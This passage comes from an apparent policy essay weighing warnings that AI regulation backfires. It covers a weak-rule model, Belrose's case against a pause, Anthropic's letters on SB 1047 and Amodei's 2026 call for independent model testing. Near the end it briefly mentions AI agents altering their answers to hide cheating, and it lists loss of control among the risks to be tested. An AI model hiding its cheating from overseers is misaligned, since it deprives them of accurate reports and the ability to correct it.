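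These calculations treat 200 injuries as twice as bad as 100, which is reasonable for road accidents but not for a disaster that ends a society. A trial also helps only if the harm builds up slowly and stops when the rule ends.

### Three warnings compared

The questions separate the weak-rule model, Belrose's case against a pause and the blanket claim that regulation always backfires.

| Question | Weak-rule model | Case against a pause | "Regulation always backfires" |
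|---|---|---|---|
| Who reacts? | Developers leave safety work to application companies | Laboratories, researchers and governments escape or exploit the pause | No answer |
| How much? | Exact in the model, but with no measurements from real companies | Figures for the hardware overhang, but not for the harm | No answer |
| What would make it false? | A floor at or above the level companies already reach | Partly clear | A single rule that works |
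| Same standard for the alternative? | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Better design? | Regulate both companies | Mostly no | None is possible |
| Changed with the evidence? | Too recent to judge | The essay predates most of the evidence | Impossible without giving up "always" |

The weak-rule model offers the most substantive warning. Laufer and colleagues give exact conditions under which a weak rule backfires, and officials could check one of them before passing a law by measuring whether existing products are already safer than the proposed floor. The model is therefore a good reason to check where a proposed floor is set, but not to oppose floors in general.

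Laws that demand only what companies already do are common in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" have passed. These modest laws are close to the range where regulation backfires in the model. But the best-known ones apply to developers, and in the model a floor on the developer alone never backfires.

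The case against a pause is more mixed. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists ten likely consequences, including some that are easy to overlook, such as governments making safety researchers wait for official approval. A long list like this can be misleading. If each of ten independent problems has a 20 percent chance of occurring, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will occur, but that doesn't show the problems together would outweigh the benefit of a pause.

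Belrose admits that "at least some aspects of the above picture are likely wrong", but she doesn't say which of them could be wrong without undermining her conclusion. Her premises imply that her argument is weaker if a pause also covers hardware, because the overhang would be smaller, or if AI was going to advance in jumps anyway, because a pause would then do less harm. Her warning is substantive when applied to a long pause that covers only software and only some countries, but less so when people use it against every kind of pause.

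The claim that regulation always backfires is false, because seat belts saved lives. Someone who claims instead that it usually backfires would need to count rules and their results, which Hirschman didn't do for the opposite claim either.

Critics rarely claim that AI interventions always backfire or fail. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047, his Californian AI bill, which was later vetoed. The firm predicted that the bill would miss its goals, hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. A critic could make the same predictions about almost any AI bill. But the firm objected to the bill "as currently drafted", which allows for a better draft, so a reader should look for the provisions it wanted to change.

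### How Amodei's position changed

In a July 2024 letter to the California Assembly, Anthropic (2024) criticized the same bill on specific grounds. It opposed letting the state sue a company over its safety plan before any harm had occurred. It saw a substantial risk that the bill and state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes. As evidence, it described how its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then discovered many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

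The letter also proposed an alternative in which companies would have to publish safety plans but could decide what went into them, and would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. This was a substantive warning that came with a better design, although lawsuits are a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay.

After legislators accepted many of the changes, Amodei signed a second letter in August. In it, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. It recommended rules that could adapt quickly, and thought more prescriptive ones might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about which precautions worked.

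Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that two ideas had "loomed large" for AI in 2023 and 2024, one of which was Hayek's knowledge problem. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021) traces it to the 1930s and 1940s debate over whether central planning could work. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it all. Applied to AI, the argument is that regulators know too little about models and businesses to write good rules.

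The other idea was the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they can see the effects, it is hard to change. Hayek's problem is a reason to wait for more information, but if Collingridge was right, that information may come too late.

Amodei's answer at the time was transparency laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic supported. They were meant to reveal the risks so that later laws could target them. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane.

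His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

This is strong evidence about cyberattacks but weaker evidence about the other dangers. Amodei himself wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. The evidence also doesn't show that regulators now know how to test for any of these dangers. The August 2024 letter made stricter rules conditional on better knowledge of what works, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June 2026 proposal that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The danger had become clearer faster than the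 methods for dealing with it, so Amodei changed his mind for a somewhat different reason from the one he had expected.

The old warning therefore still has some force, and Amodei repeats it in a footnote. When Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the likely result was that unimportant ones took up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A legislature takes much longer than a company to rewrite such a list, so his proposal leaves many of the details to evaluators and an agency.

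The change is also less simple than the essay suggests. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, had already asked the US Senate to require models to pass safety tests before release. He compared AI to cars and aeroplanes then too, and accepted that strict standards might slow development substantially, but he also said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. So he went from binding tests to transparency and back again, partly for political reasons, since the essay says that modest measures had "felt like all that was possible".

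Amodei also has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

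The proposal's details only partly support this suspicion. The proposal applies to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would spare most start-ups. But Anthropic already does much of this testing, so the new duties might add more to its large rivals' costs than to its own.

The power to block models could also hurt Anthropic. Days after the essay appeared, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) told investors in its headline that the government could now shut the company down. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the standard behind the order across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

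The company had just asked for a power to block models, and it was now objecting to the first use of something like it. The objection may be consistent with the request, because Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order came without an independent evaluation or a detailed explanation. But a company can also support a power in general and oppose it whenever it applies to its own products.

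Amodei renewed his call for federal rules at the end of November. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that the company's shares soared the same day. Perhaps investors thought the rules would do Anthropic little harm, or doubted that Congress would pass them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company.

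Sunstein warns that it is risky to call a reform bad because companies like it, or good because they dislike it. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the thresholds and the choice of testers, but not to reject the idea of testing. He does fairly well on the question of whether his view changes with the evidence. He said in 2024 that it might change, and in 2026 he gave a specific reason for changing it, though that reason doesn't support everything he asks for.

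### Dangers nobody can describe yet

These questions seem unfair to someone who senses a danger but can't explain it. A doctor who felt uneasy about thalidomide in 1960 might have been unable to say what harm it would do, but would have been right to worry. Amodei's footnote about unexpected risks shows that AI developers have similar experiences.

A critic who can't give a mechanism for a harm can sometimes say how often similar harms have occurred. Suppose that 5 of the last 50 powerful models had a serious flaw that nobody had predicted. That is a reason to be careful with the next one, even if nobody can guess what its flaw might be. This warning is substantive because it depends on the record of a particular kind of product, and it would become much weaker if the next 200 models had no such flaws.

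An unknown danger is a better reason to look for problems than to ban or permit something outright. For example, an engineer who writes as prof serious recommended an observatory in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026). It would have the technical staff to study how people use AI, collect reports of accidents and near misses, and hear from people whom AI has harmed. It would take its findings directly to officials who could quickly restrict a particular use or order changes to a system.

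prof serious fears a vicious circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. This is a serious objection to bans. It is a poor objection to rules that make companies test their models or report accidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

Monitoring also works only if the harm starts small or near misses come first. Before AI agents attacked anyone, an observatory could have noticed them altering their answers to hide cheating. But it couldn't take back a model's weights once they were published, so someone has to look for danger before a release like that.

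### Who has to supply the evidence

When evidence is lacking, demanding it favors the side that doesn't bear the burden of proof. Belrose put that burden on pause advocates by comparing AI with other new technologies. A commenter replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance of causing one can't rely on that comparison. If neither side could prove its case, each would win by default under its own view of who bears the burden.

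The numerical example shows how much harm a default can do. Suppose the rule with a 30 percent chance of backfiring would cause 100 injuries if it did, but would prevent a net 40 injuries on average. Legislators who insisted on being 95 percent sure that it wouldn't backfire would reject it, and 40 more people would be hurt on average. Regulators would make the opposite mistake if they banned every product that its maker couldn't prove safe.

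The phrase "burden of proof" covers two separate decisions. Officials have to decide what to do now, and should choose whatever looks best on the evidence they have, without favoring either side by default. They also have to decide who should gather more evidence, which should usually be whoever can do it most easily. For example, a developer knows whether it cut its safety team after a law made its customers responsible for safety, while an outsider may never find out.

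Companies have little reason to disclose facts that would lead to stricter rules, so officials may have to require disclosure. They can also disregard figures that nobody can check, such as a claim that a rule would cost a company $50 million a year when the company won't show its accounts. Some evidence won't exist unless the public pays for it, and in 2023 Amodei asked senators to fund research on how to measure what AI systems can do.

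### Trials and expiry dates

When a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to persuade the legislature to renew it, rather than its opponents having to persuade the legislature to repeal it. If legislators also decide in advance what they will measure, neither side can choose its evidence after seeing the results.

The Anthropic proposal includes several measures like this. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Legislators could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit that choice as evaluators gained experience. One option would let the agency restrict a model immediately in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would limit the damage from a mistaken order, though even a short restriction can do harm, as the interruption to Mythos 5 did.

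Limits on regulation can expire too. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global. The time limit makes the measure easier to reverse, but it could stop states, which CSIS calls "laboratories of democracy", from trying different rules. Congress would learn more by letting a few states keep their laws and comparing them with the rest.

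Companies may behave differently when they know a rule is temporary. A developer that would dismiss its safety staff under a permanent law might keep them under one that could lapse in a year, so a short trial could miss the reaction that the weak-rule model predicts. A company that wants the law to lapse might also exaggerate the difficulties it causes. Temporary rules can also become permanent, as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did.

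A pause on AI development is especially hard to test in this way. Most measures do their harm while they are in force, so ending them limits the damage. But if Belrose is right about the hardware overhang, much of a pause's harm comes when it ends, so a long trial could seem successful until then.

A pause of six months would avoid most of that problem, because the overhang would still be small. It would also provide some of the evidence missing from the 2023 debate, including whether governments outside the pause joined it or raised their spending, whether developers rented more computers abroad, and how many researchers changed employers. Few people would move to another country for six months, so the results would probably understate how much work a longer pause would drive away.
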